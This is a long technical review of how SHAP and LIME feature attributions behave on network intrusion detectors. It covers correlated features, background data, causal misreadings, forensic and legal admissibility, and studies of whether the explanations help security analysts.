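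When features carry nearly the same information, chance in training often determines which one ranks higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful (its order matches what the model does), stable (retraining doesn't change the order) and complete (no features tie). If two counters are interchangeable, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong for one of them, unless it ranks the two counters as tied.

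How unequally importance is split between two correlated features depends on the kind of model. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive that the ratio of the two features' importance is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the feature that training happens to favour looks about ten times as important as the other. The formula is for an idealised model, and their experiments suggest a correction that makes the ratio smaller. In random forests, the two features' importance converges as trees are added. Across the 77 public datasets they surveyed, feature rankings changed in 68% when they retrained the model.

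One recommendation is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and report ties, which cuts reversals to under 1%. The average suits a report on which features a type of detector tends to use. It is less suitable for explaining a single alert, because it describes all the retrained models and only one of them raised the alert.

*Conditional* Shapley values address the problem differently, by filling in the missing columns with values that fit the known ones. If the first counter reads 24,600 bytes, the second must too, so the detector never scores a row in which they disagree. Ordinary SHAP ignores the known columns when it fills in the missing ones, and so do recent versions of TreeSHAP by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Conditional values are also called *on-manifold*, after the "data manifold", the region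 of possible inputs where real data lie. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) developed methods for calculating them.

The fourth row of the table gives the conditional values, assuming that the byte counters are unrelated to the number of connections and that ordinary flows nearly always have background values. The scores are now the same whichever counter the detector reads, but only because SHAP no longer distinguishes a counter the detector reads from one correlated with it. The second counter gets 0.17 even when the detector never reads it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a real mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. In the same way, a developer looking for a shortcut could wrongly conclude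 that a detector uses time-to-live.

The value for the number of connections also rises, from 0.30 to 0.37, only because the data describe volume twice. The result of Caraker and colleagues still applies to conditional values when the features have equal causal effects, and here those values are tied.

Conditional Shapley values are also harder to calculate than ordinary ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the available methods trade accuracy against computing time. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) offers many of these methods, and its documentation advises against the shortcut of assuming that features are independent. Conditional values may not help people, either. In an audit with human analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that they raised the analysts' confidence but not their accuracy.

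*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends ordinary SHAP values for explaining the model and conditional ones for exploring relationships in the data. For an intrusion detector, this means using ordinary SHAP for debugging and conditional SHAP for learning which measurements carry information about attacks. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that limits ordinary SHAP to plausible inputs. In a test with two correlated features, one of which the model ignored, the correlation affected this method's scores for the ignored feature much less than it affected conditional scores. At a correlation of 0.99 the two methods behaved alike, so the compromise would help little with the two byte counters.

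Scoring the group as one feature is simpler. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) proposes this for near-duplicates, although it uses a different score from SHAP's. In the table, group scoring restores the original 0.40 and 0.30. It doesn't show which counter the detector uses, but an analyst rarely needs to know that. Deleting an exact duplicate before training is even simpler.

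### Encoding and background data

A detector can receive a port number as a number, a range, or a set of yes/no columns, and the choice changes the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect with data on American incomes in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. For one person, age had the highest SHAP score, 0.99. They then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced the person's exact age with the median of its range. With the same model and explainer, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

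Retraining the model on ages grouped into five or ten ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Because retraining produces a different model, these larger shifts are not purely an effect of the explanation. Similarly, if a developer of a network detector groups all ports below 1024, the detector can't tell the login service on port 22 from a web server on port 80, and a low score for "port" may reflect the grouping more than the attack.

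Splitting a feature into yes/no columns causes another problem. If the protocol becomes "is TCP", "is UDP" and "is ICMP", a TCP flow can get credit both for being TCP and for not being UDP. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all the columns that came from one feature. This avoids listing the protocol twice, but SHAP and LIME can still build a flow that is both TCP and UDP, or neither, because the columns remain separate.

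Recoding a feature can even change its score from zero to nonzero without changing the model's predictions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes two equivalent linear models that differ only in whether 0 stands for male or female. With a row of zeros as the background, a man's sex gets a score of 0 in one model and −10 in the other. Recoding a "connection accepted" column as "connection refused" could have the same effect in an intrusion detector. Using column averages as the background solves the problem for linear models, but the averages can describe a flow that doesn't exist, such as one that is 80% TCP and 20% UDP.

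The mail server example earlier showed that the choice of background can move all the credit from one feature to another. A background drawn from a benchmark can also have a less obvious effect, which is to shrink the credit each feature gets. Suppose half of its rows are ordinary flows and half are attacks that the invented detector can't distinguish from the suspicious flow. SHAP averages over the background rows, so bytes sent gets 0.20 instead of 0.40, and the number of connections gets 0.15 instead of 0.30. If every row were such an attack, both would get 0, though the detector would still score the flow at 0.80. A random sample of the NSL-KDD training set would be a similar mixture, since nearly half of its rows are attacks.

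The background should therefore depend on the question. Harmless flows suit an analyst who asks why a flow looks abnormal, and other password-guessing attacks suit one who asks what is unusual about a particular password-guessing attack. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues in general for choosing the background to fit the comparison the user wants. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks background records that resemble the anomaly. This would mean comparing a large night-time transfer with other large night-time transfers, so that the explanation shows more than its size and timing.

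*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP scores and rankings became more stable as the background dataset grew, and recommends using as many rows as possible. It tested only one dataset and one neural network. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one sample from each of four time-series datasets and changed only the background set, ten times. Of the methods compared, KernelSHAP's explanations changed the most.

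Readers can judge these choices only if papers report them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It includes the model output explained, the grouping of features, the background, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and the random seeds. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* would fail several items because it leaves out its seeds and LIME settings.

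No checklist can rule out bad faith, because a developer can deliberately build a model that gives innocuous explanations for objectionable decisions.

### A score is not a cause

An attribution describes how a model's output depends on its inputs, whereas a causal claim describes what would happen in the world if someone changed something. The two are easy to confuse because ordinary SHAP does intervene in a sense, by changing the numbers that go into the model. Editing the "bytes sent" column lowers the model's score but doesn't change how much data the intruder sends.

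In intrusion detection, the attack usually causes the feature values. A password-guessing tool, for example, sends many small packets in quick succession. A feature with a high attribution is therefore often a symptom of the attack, and suppressing it could leave the attack just as effective and harder to detect.

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that applied papers have drawn from attributions without support. The first is that a feature caused the prediction. This ignores the score's dependence on the background. In the invented detector, bytes sent scored 0.40 against ordinary traffic but 0.60 against the mail server's. The second is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. Against ordinary traffic, returning bytes sent to its background value lowers the detector's output by 0.60, although its SHAP score is 0.40. The third is that one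 feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, here attacks, when the scores describe only one trained model.

Even the sign of a score can mislead. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and carbohydrate intake. High intake gets a negative score because a large breakfast could explain high glucose without diabetes, not because carbohydrates protect against the disease. Similarly, a column that records whether the nightly backup was running could lower a detector's score for a large transfer, because the backup would explain it, but running more backups would not prevent data theft.

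Causal effects are also usually averages. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which explains why one input's prediction differs from the baseline, from an average causal effect, which measures how changing a feature alters the outcome across a population. An explanation of one alert can't provide that average. Combining thousands of explanations describes the detector better, but it still doesn't measure a feature's effect on real-world outcomes.

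Some researchers try to build causal knowledge into the scores. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses one algorithm to infer from the data which features influence others, and a second to estimate how strongly. Other versions change the weights in the Shapley average to reflect a partly known causal structure. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out that this causal structure is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Flow data are a partial exception because some links hold by definition. For example, the number and size of packets determine the total bytes.

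A causal version of SHAP only accounts for links between columns in the data. A flow record usually has no column for whether the login server required a second factor, so the method could not estimate what that requirement would have changed, and a budget decision depends on that effect.

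## Can SHAP and LIME explanations serve as forensic evidence?

A SHAP or LIME explanation can document one step in an examiner's reasoning, but it can't show that the classifier was right, which is what a court mostly wants to know. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such explanations into investigations, but so far they have tested them on benchmark traffic and on machines they infected themselves, not with practising examiners on real cases.

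### What an examiner has to show

Suppose a classifier labels a workstation's traffic malicious, and an examiner relies partly on that label to report that the workstation took part in an attack. The other side will ask whether the result is repeatable, how often the method is wrong, how the examiner got from the raw data to the conclusion, and whether someone can defend each step under questioning.

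A second examiner with the same file should get the same explanation. TreeSHAP can do this. LIME and sampled KernelSHAP can too, but only if the second examiner also has the same settings, software version and random seed. Fixing the seed is a weak defence, because an opposing expert can change it and may get a different explanation.

**A known error rate.** An explanation of a classifier's output involves two error rates, how often the classifier mislabels a flow and how often the explanation misdescribes the classifier. An examiner can measure the first with labelled data that resemble the case. Nobody can measure the second directly on a real detector, because there is no known correct explanation to compare with.

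Forensic evidence needs a documented chain from data to conclusion. Alam and Altiparmak (2024), in *XAI-CF*, a survey of explainable AI in digital forensics, stress that investigators must not change the original data. Examiners therefore copy disks through write blockers, devices that prevent changes to the original. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same rule to machine learning by keeping each original dataset read-only and recording its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They also log the input, output and time of every later step. For a SHAP explanation, the log would also need to include the model file, the background data and the settings.

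An expert has to defend the explanation against questions such as "Would another background dataset have put another feature first?" For many detectors, the answer is yes. That doesn't make the explanation wrong, but the expert must be able to say why the chosen background suits the case.

### Two forensic frameworks

Alam and Altiparmak selected 69 articles published between 2016 and 2025 and reviewed 19 studies that apply explanations to forensic work. From these and general research on explainable AI, they drew up four groups of requirements for explanations, which should be trustworthy, understandable, authentic and interactive. Authenticity is the most useful of these for a court. It means the explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately and completely, and the evidence is genuine and legally collected.

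They also warn about surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complicated one, as LIME's linear fit does. A surrogate can make the same predictions as the original for different reasons, which could lead an examiner to a different decision. One check they describe is to compare the black-box model's performance with that of a transparent one and reject the explanation if the gap is above a threshold. They don't say what the threshold should be.

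Alam and Altiparmak propose a system with five layers: collecting evidence, classifying it, letting an analyst question the system, checking the explanation against legal requirements, and writing the report. For example, an analyst could ask why the system flagged a log entry and what would have to change for it to look harmless. They present the system as a diagram with descriptions, but they did not build it and leave its detailed design to future work.

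*Towards a unified XAI-based framework for digital forensic investigations* (Khalid, Iqbal and Fung, 2024), presented at the Asia-Pacific meeting of the digital forensics conference DFRWS, describes a framework with modules for data collection, the AI model and the explanation. A person checks the results at every stage. Khalid, Iqbal and Fung tried the framework on two kinds of evidence.

The first was computer memory. Khalid and colleagues infected virtual machines running Windows 7, 10 and 11 with malware, by browsing suspicious sites or running known samples, and saved 27 copies of memory, some from clean machines. They left out the Windows 11 copies because their tools couldn't read them, and described each running program in the rest by up to 55 features. A random forest correctly classified about 95% of programs as malicious or benign.

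Khalid and colleagues used LIME to explain one randomly chosen program and SHAP to rank features overall. SHAP's top features included the process ID and the ID of the parent process. Windows assigns these numbers as programs start, so they have little to do with what a program does. They probably ranked high because the researchers started the malware by hand, after the system's own programs were running. The classifier may therefore have learned the order of events in the experiment. The researchers list the two IDs without comment, although finding such problems is one of the best reasons to compute an explanation.

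In their second trial, Khalid and colleagues used a decision tree on UNSW-NB15. It reached 98.4% accuracy when only separating attacks from normal traffic and 85.1% when also identifying the type of attack. They again used LIME to explain a random example. They did not measure fidelity or stability in either trial, so they showed that the steps can run in sequence but not that the explanations are reliable.

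Alam and Altiparmak describe an earlier experiment that better supports using explanations in forensics. Hall and colleagues hid a 16-digit code in certain images and videos and trained models to find the marked files on 23 disk images. LIME showed that the image model was using features other than the code. In a real case, this would be a good reason to discard the model before anyone relied on it. According to Alam and Altiparmak, LIME also sometimes failed in that experiment, for example when features interacted.

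### XGBoost and TabNet on UNSW-NB15

*Explainable AI for Forensic Analysis* (Hermosilla, Berríos and Allende-Cid, 2025) addresses this question most directly. It compares explanations of two classifiers, XGBoost and TabNet. TabNet is a neural network for tabular data that selects which columns to use at each step, so it produces its own measure of feature importance.

They split 175,341 flows from UNSW-NB15 into 70% for training, 20% for validation (to decide when to stop training) and 10% for testing. They kept 39 of the 49 columns, dropping addresses, ports and timestamps because a model could memorise them. They explained both models with KernelSHAP and LIME and reported the agreement between the two methods' top features, the explanations' fidelity, and their stability when the input changes slightly.

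| | XGBoost | TabNet |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between SHAP and LIME (Jaccard index) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stability | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy in validation | 97.8% | 97.68% |
| Accuracy in testing | 85.91% | 84.41% |
| Macro AUC in testing (average over ten classes) | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The agreement is high. If each list had ten features, an index of 0.82 means that SHAP and LIME shared about nine of them and 0.65 about eight, whereas two random lists from 39 columns would share two or three. Alqahtani and colleagues found indices of only 0.11 to 0.43 on other datasets. Agreement doesn't show that either list is right, or that the features are related to attacks.

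SHAP ranked the source's time-to-live far ahead of every other feature for XGBoost, and ranked a count derived from time-to-live first for TabNet. Time-to-live is one of the giveaway features that Flood and colleagues found in this dataset. These rankings are therefore worrying as court evidence, because they largely reflect how a laboratory in Canberra set up its computers.

Hermosilla and colleagues conclude that SHAP suits forensic reports, audits and legal documentation, while LIME suits triage and quick diagnosis. They recommend using both.

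### Does any score separate SHAP from LIME?

None of the scores shows whether SHAP or LIME is better. The table has a column for each classifier but none for the explanation methods. The Jaccard index compares SHAP with LIME, but it is symmetrical and measures only how much they overlap.

The fidelity and stability scores are also hard to interpret. Hermosilla and colleagues read them in three incompatible ways. In their results, they use the scores to compare explanations of XGBoost with explanations of TabNet. A paragraph later, they treat the TabNet scores as a measure of TabNet's own attention mechanism and conclude that it can't replace SHAP and LIME. In the discussion, they attribute the XGBoost scores to XGBoost "interpreted with SHAP". They also don't give a formula for either score or say how many flows they tested.

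The study included no structured comparison of SHAP and LIME, a gap it lists for future work, so its recommendation rests on SHAP's theoretical properties and earlier literature. Those properties are real, but they don't make KernelSHAP repeatable. TreeSHAP would have given exact, repeatable scores for XGBoost, but the study used KernelSHAP for both models.

The settings they report raise further doubts:

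- **KernelSHAP** used 100 feature combinations per flow. The software's default for 39 columns would be 2,126, so the scores are much rougher estimates than usual.
- **LIME** had a kernel width of 0.75. The default for 39 columns is 0.75 times the square root of 39, or about 4.7. With a width of exactly 0.75, a sample that differs from the flow in ten columns would have a weight of about 0.0001, against 0.80 with the default. LIME would then have almost nothing to fit. They probably used the default and reported only its first factor, but another examiner couldn't know that.

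Speed doesn't clearly support the division of labour either. KernelSHAP took more than 8.3 seconds per flow, with no time reported for LIME. At that rate, explaining 1,000 flows takes about two hours and twenty minutes, which is too slow for live alerts but acceptable in an investigation that lasts weeks.

It is also odd to recommend LIME for triage on the grounds that its explanations are too unstable for a report. An analyst with a few minutes per alert is less likely to notice a bad explanation than an examiner preparing for court.

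### What is a good explanation of a poor model worth?

Both classifiers did much worse in testing than in validation. Hermosilla and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the models learned details of the training data that don't apply to new data. The macro AUC of 0.37 looks even worse, because it is below chance and would mean that the model tends to rank flows in the wrong order.

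The 12-point gap between the validation and test scores is surprising, because both sets of flows come from the same file and have the same mix of attacks. Khalid and colleagues' decision tree got almost the same two scores on this dataset, 98.4% when it separated attacks from normal traffic and 85.1% when it named the type. Hermosilla and colleagues describe an XGBoost model set up for two classes but show test results for ten. The validation score may therefore belong to the easier two-class task, in which case the drop is not evidence of overfitting.

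The mean AUC of 0.37 is probably an error too. The models recognised more than 95% of normal traffic and of the large "Generic" attack class. If these two classes had AUCs of about 0.9, the other eight would have to average about 0.24 to produce that mean. It would be strange for a model to rank eight classes backwards so consistently, and a simpler explanation is that the evaluation code matched some scores to the wrong classes.

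The classifier mislabels about 2,500 of the 17,500 test flows, and SHAP and LIME will explain each of these errors as neatly as a correct label. Explanations of a model that is reliably wrong can still score well on fidelity and stability, because neither measure depends on the model being right. For example, if a detector labeled every flow with a time-to-live of 254 as an attack, an explanation that named time-to-live would be perfectly faithful and stable, but worthless as evidence that a particular flow on another network was an attack.

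Such an explanation can still help a developer find the fault, and it can help the opposing side's expert show that the model used something irrelevant. For the party that relies on the classifier, it mostly makes a weak conclusion look stronger.

Hermosilla and colleagues say they included the weak models to see how SHAP and LIME behave under varying conditions, and because investigators often encounter poorly performing or partly trained models. This is a fair reason to study them, but the experiment needed a good model for comparison to show whether explanation scores fall as the classifier gets worse. In their experiment, XGBoost had the lower AUC and the better explanation scores. They conclude that explanation quality can degrade with a poorly trained model, although they did not test this.

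Later adjustments raised the macro AUC to 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.66 for TabNet. The paper does not report fidelity, stability or agreement for the adjusted models. It does warn that overfitted models can produce explanations that look convincing but fail in practice, and that an audit has to consider how well the model generalises.

### Training on synthetic traffic

Vela and Pellicer address a different problem. Real traffic contains personal information, and rules on handling evidence may forbid using it to train a model. They therefore generated artificial flows that imitate real ones, trained XGBoost on them, and tested the model on real traffic. They used TreeSHAP to explain its decisions.

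For comparison, they also trained models on real flows and on a mixture. The table shows each model's macro-F1 on real traffic.

| Dataset | Features | Trained on real flows | Trained on synthetic flows | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Training on synthetic data worked for CIC-IDS2017 but failed for the other two datasets. On UNSW-NB15 the model caught only a fifth of attacks, and 84% of its alerts were false. On Kitsune it caught every attack, but the reported accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 94% of harmless traffic.

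Vela and Pellicer attribute the difference to the number of features and suggest that synthetic training suits datasets with at least 30 numeric ones. Their own results don't support that threshold, because synthetic training failed on UNSW-NB15, which has 45 features, 39 of which Hermosilla and colleagues used as model inputs. Three datasets are also too few to set a threshold.

Their explanation for the weak result with mixed flows on CIC-IDS2017, that 78% of the mixture is harmless, is also doubtful. About 80% of the original dataset is harmless, and the model trained on real flows scored 0.97.

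They compared the synthetic data with the original using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The averages were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.34. They take these gaps as a sign that the synthetic data protect privacy, but this is weak evidence, because a dataset can differ from the original on average and still contain near-copies of individual records. The statistic also didn't predict how useful the synthetic data were, since Kitsune had the smallest gap and the worst detector.

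Vela and Pellicer argue that an explanation should reflect the model, come out the same every time and make sense to non-specialists. They prefer SHAP to LIME because they say SHAP meets all three criteria. The first two claims are reasonable for TreeSHAP on XGBoost, but Vela and Pellicer never ran LIME, so their study adds no new evidence for the comparison. A table rates the stability of SHAP's explanations "High" without giving a number.

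An examiner can easily infer more than the scores support. For one flagged flow, Vela and Pellicer suggest writing in the report that the duration, volume and packet counts are together consistent with data theft. The classifier was trained only to separate harmless from malicious traffic, so "data theft" is the examiner's own inference and would need its own evidence.

A table that translates features into forensic findings has a similar problem. It lists flow duration as a sign of persistent connections for both port scans and password guessing, although Vela and Pellicer describe port scans as a series of extremely short flows. A large SHAP score for duration means duration mattered to the model, so the examiner has to look at the value to see whether the flow was long or short.

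The study's main theme is traceability, but it is inconsistent about which generator produced its synthetic data. The methods section names CTGAN, while the discussion of limitations attributes the results to a Gaussian copula and recommends CTGAN as an alternative. A second examiner couldn't rebuild the model without knowing which generator was used.

The careful handling of files is still worth copying, and so is the caution about causes. Vela and Pellicer write that SHAP values can't prove malicious intent and should support an expert's judgment, not replace it. They also say the method needs trials with certified examiners before anyone uses it in formal investigations. They suggest comparing reports from examiners who have SHAP with reports from those who don't.

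### Would it pass the tests for expert evidence?

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method: whether it can be and has been tested, peer review, its error rate, standards for using it, and general acceptance among specialists. The list is flexible, and a method need not satisfy every factor.

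| *Daubert* factor | The classifier | The SHAP or LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Easy on labelled data, but the tests described so far used benchmarks, not the network in dispute | Researchers can delete features or repeat runs, with results that vary by method and dataset |
| Peer review | Many published detectors | Both methods have been in the literature since 2016–17 |
| Error rate | Measurable, but it changes with the network and the share of attacks | No agreed measure |
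| Standards | International standards cover handling evidence and validating methods | No standard settings, and software defaults have changed |
| General acceptance | Common in research | Common in research, with open disagreement about what the scores mean |

The error rate is the hardest factor for both SHAP and LIME to satisfy. Hermosilla and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted way to benchmark forensic explanations. Peer review is the easiest factor to satisfy, but it supports the general method more than its use in a particular case with a particular background dataset.

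Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap when a non-expert witness repeats an AI system's conclusion.

A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The original draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to advance that draft. Many commentators had thought "machine-generated" too broad. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances,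 an expert.

The redraft is not law and may never become law. It would need another round of public comment, and before that the committee planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay changes little for an examiner who testifies in person, because Rule 702 applies either way.

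The note attached to the redraft is still a useful guide to how judges may think about unexplained models. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The side offering the evidence can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. Nothing in the note suggests that a good explanation can make up for missing validation.

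The committee would also have judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A detector trained on UNSW-NB15 and applied to a company's own network would do badly on the first two, however good its SHAP charts were.

It also matters whether the opposing side has enough information and access to test the system. Providing this can conflict with security. Alam and Altiparmak count the accused among the people who may need an explanation, but point out that the same knowledge could help them evade detection. An examiner who wants to use SHAP scores in court should expect to hand over the model and the background data, because the opposing side can't check the scores without them.

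### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves the admissibility of evidence mostly to national law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if police or prosecutors use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, or if they help judges interpret facts and law. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, keep automatic logs, state the system's accuracy, allow human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

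A company's own intrusion detector will often fall outside this category. The most obvious route to a high-risk label is being a safety component of critical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The same classifier could become high-risk if the police used it to assess evidence.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of SHAP scores would probably not be enough, because it explains the model's output but not what an investigator or prosecutor did with it. The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other technique.

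### Has anyone used them in court?

Hermosilla and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the literature contained no documented case of SHAP or LIME explanations serving directly as expert testimony. They support their view of the methods' potential with the two forensic frameworks described above, but their reference list credits both to placeholder names, "Author, A." and "Researcher, C."

Later work shows no sign of change. In the January 2026 version of their survey, Alam and Altiparmak still describe courtroom use as a possibility, and in July Vela and Pellicer found very little research on SHAP in working forensic practice. This evidence is limited because trial courts often admit expert testimony without publishing an opinion, and academic surveys would miss those cases.

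For now, the most defensible use of a SHAP or LIME explanation is to guide the examiner to other records that can serve as proof. In the password-guessing example, SHAP might show that the number of recent connections raised the score. The examiner would then check the login server's log for a run of failed attempts from that address, perhaps followed by a successful one. The log records the account and the time, and an opposing expert can read it without knowing anything about the classifier. If the log shows no such attempts, the alert was probably wrong, and the examiner should not cite the explanation in the report as support for it.

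## Do the explanations help security analysts decide?

There is little evidence that SHAP or LIME helps analysts decide better or faster. Analysts mostly like the idea of an explanation, and some say it makes them trust a tool more. Researchers often treat these opinions as signs of better decisions, but an analyst can like and trust an explanation and still reach the wrong verdict. In the audit mentioned earlier, conditional Shapley values raised analysts' confidence but not their accuracy.

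### What analysts say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts, team leads and managers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. They recruited the participants between November 2021 and September 2022. Fifteen thought it would help to see which features most influenced a model's decision, which is what SHAP and LIME show. Sixteen thought similar past examples would help, and 14 thought a confidence score would.

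Only three of the 18 had used a tool that highlighted features, so most were judging the idea of such a tool. The example in the interview guide was also unusually clear: a file was classified as malicious because it contacted servers known to control malware. They might have been less keen on an explanation like "Encoded Feature 31 > 0.04", which LIME produced for one of the flows described earlier. For most of them, the number of false alarms kept machine-learning tools out of their work more than the lack of explanations did.

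Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, surveyed security professionals and showed them two mock-up dashboards. Many respondents had little or no experience with SHAP or LIME. Respondents overall most valued a confidence score and a link from the alert to a known attacker, technique or past incident, though they were also interested in feature contributions. The survey drew 236 responses, some written by AI. Three researchers removed those, but the paper doesn't give the number left, so it is hard to know how much weight the preferences deserve.

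### Trust is not accuracy

In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh trained an XGBoost detector that classified 99% of test cases correctly, explained it with LIME, and asked nine experts to rate the result. The experts were three academics, three machine-learning engineers who had entered security competitions on Kaggle, two people who regularly answered questions about threat detection on Stack Overflow, and one cybersecurity engineer. The paper does not describe any of them as working in a security operations centre.

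Six of the nine participants said they trusted the model based on the explanations, and three said the explanations lacked detail. Five thought they might use the model to make decisions, three were unsure and one would not. Durojaye and Naiseh conclude that the model meets its goal of being explainable and trustworthy.

That conclusion needs a comparison group, because the experts also knew that the detector was very accurate and might have trusted it just as much without LIME. They made no decisions about alerts, so the study can't show whether their trust was justified. One item asked whether they could count on the model "to be correct all the time". Five agreed, but no detector is always correct, and an analyst who believes one is will miss its mistakes.

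### SHAP in a live security team

The most realistic test of SHAP took place in a working team of eleven analysts. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added TreeSHAP to a classifier that flags malicious files such as PDFs. For each file, the tool listed the ten features that most influenced the classifier. The researchers logged what the analysts did for 36 days before adding the tool and 43 days afterwards.

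The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further work. They opened an older explanation display for 2 of the 9 events before the switch to TreeSHAP, and the TreeSHAP display for 2 of the 8 events after it. The researchers report no improvement in decision accuracy and call the deployment a failure for this task.

Seventeen events are far too few to rule out a modest benefit. The published log also records whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. The time figures are unreliable too. Events whose explanations the analysts opened took 85 minutes on average before the change and 724 minutes afterwards, but only because one event stayed open for almost a day. The low use of the tool is a more reliable finding, and the researchers give several reasons for it.

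- The display was in a separate file-scanning program, while analysts made their decisions mainly in the incident tracking system, which already showed the classifier's verdict.
- Some analysts missed the one-day training and gave that as their reason for not using the tool.
- Other software stopped the obvious malware automatically, so analysts saw mostly hard cases in which accurate detectors contradicted each other. Working out why one detector had flagged a file was often slower than examining the file.
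- Checking the classifier was not part of the analysts' job.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who maintained the model and whose job included understanding it. They were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were, but still wanted changes, above all a measure of how certain the prediction was. They also found a list of ten features confusing because it covered only a small part of what went into the score.

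### Controlled experiments

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested SHAP directly, but not on security data. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model's positive predictions were right. The model used five features from census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw each of ten cases twice, first with only the data and the model's confidence score, then with SHAP scores as well.

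Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and further testing put any real difference within five percentage points, which is stronger evidence that SHAP had little effect than a non-significant result alone. Self-reported mental effort didn't change either. A second experiment, in which each person saw SHAP for only half the cases, also found no significant benefit.

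The students' written comments suggest that they relied mostly on the data and then on the confidence score. When a SHAP explanation looked odd, they tended to adjust the confidence score up or down. SHAP may have helped little here because people can read five features without it. A flow record with 80 columns is a fairer test, and Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort only when there were many features.

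*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured accuracy, time and trust. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 security alerts, four with each style of explanation. The "what if" style described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would rank lower if the source address were not on a threat list.

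| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| "What if" conditions | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The style of explanation mattered. The styles in the last two rows both did better than the confidence bar and the plain text, and the difference between those two is not statistically significant. Text was quickest, though novices sometimes accepted it without questioning it.

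Every participant always had an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that having one is better than having none. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendation was right. If it was nearly always right, an explanation style that merely persuaded people to follow it would have scored well. None of the styles was SHAP or LIME. Rajhans recommends showing raw feature contributions to senior analysts who want more detail, but did not test this.

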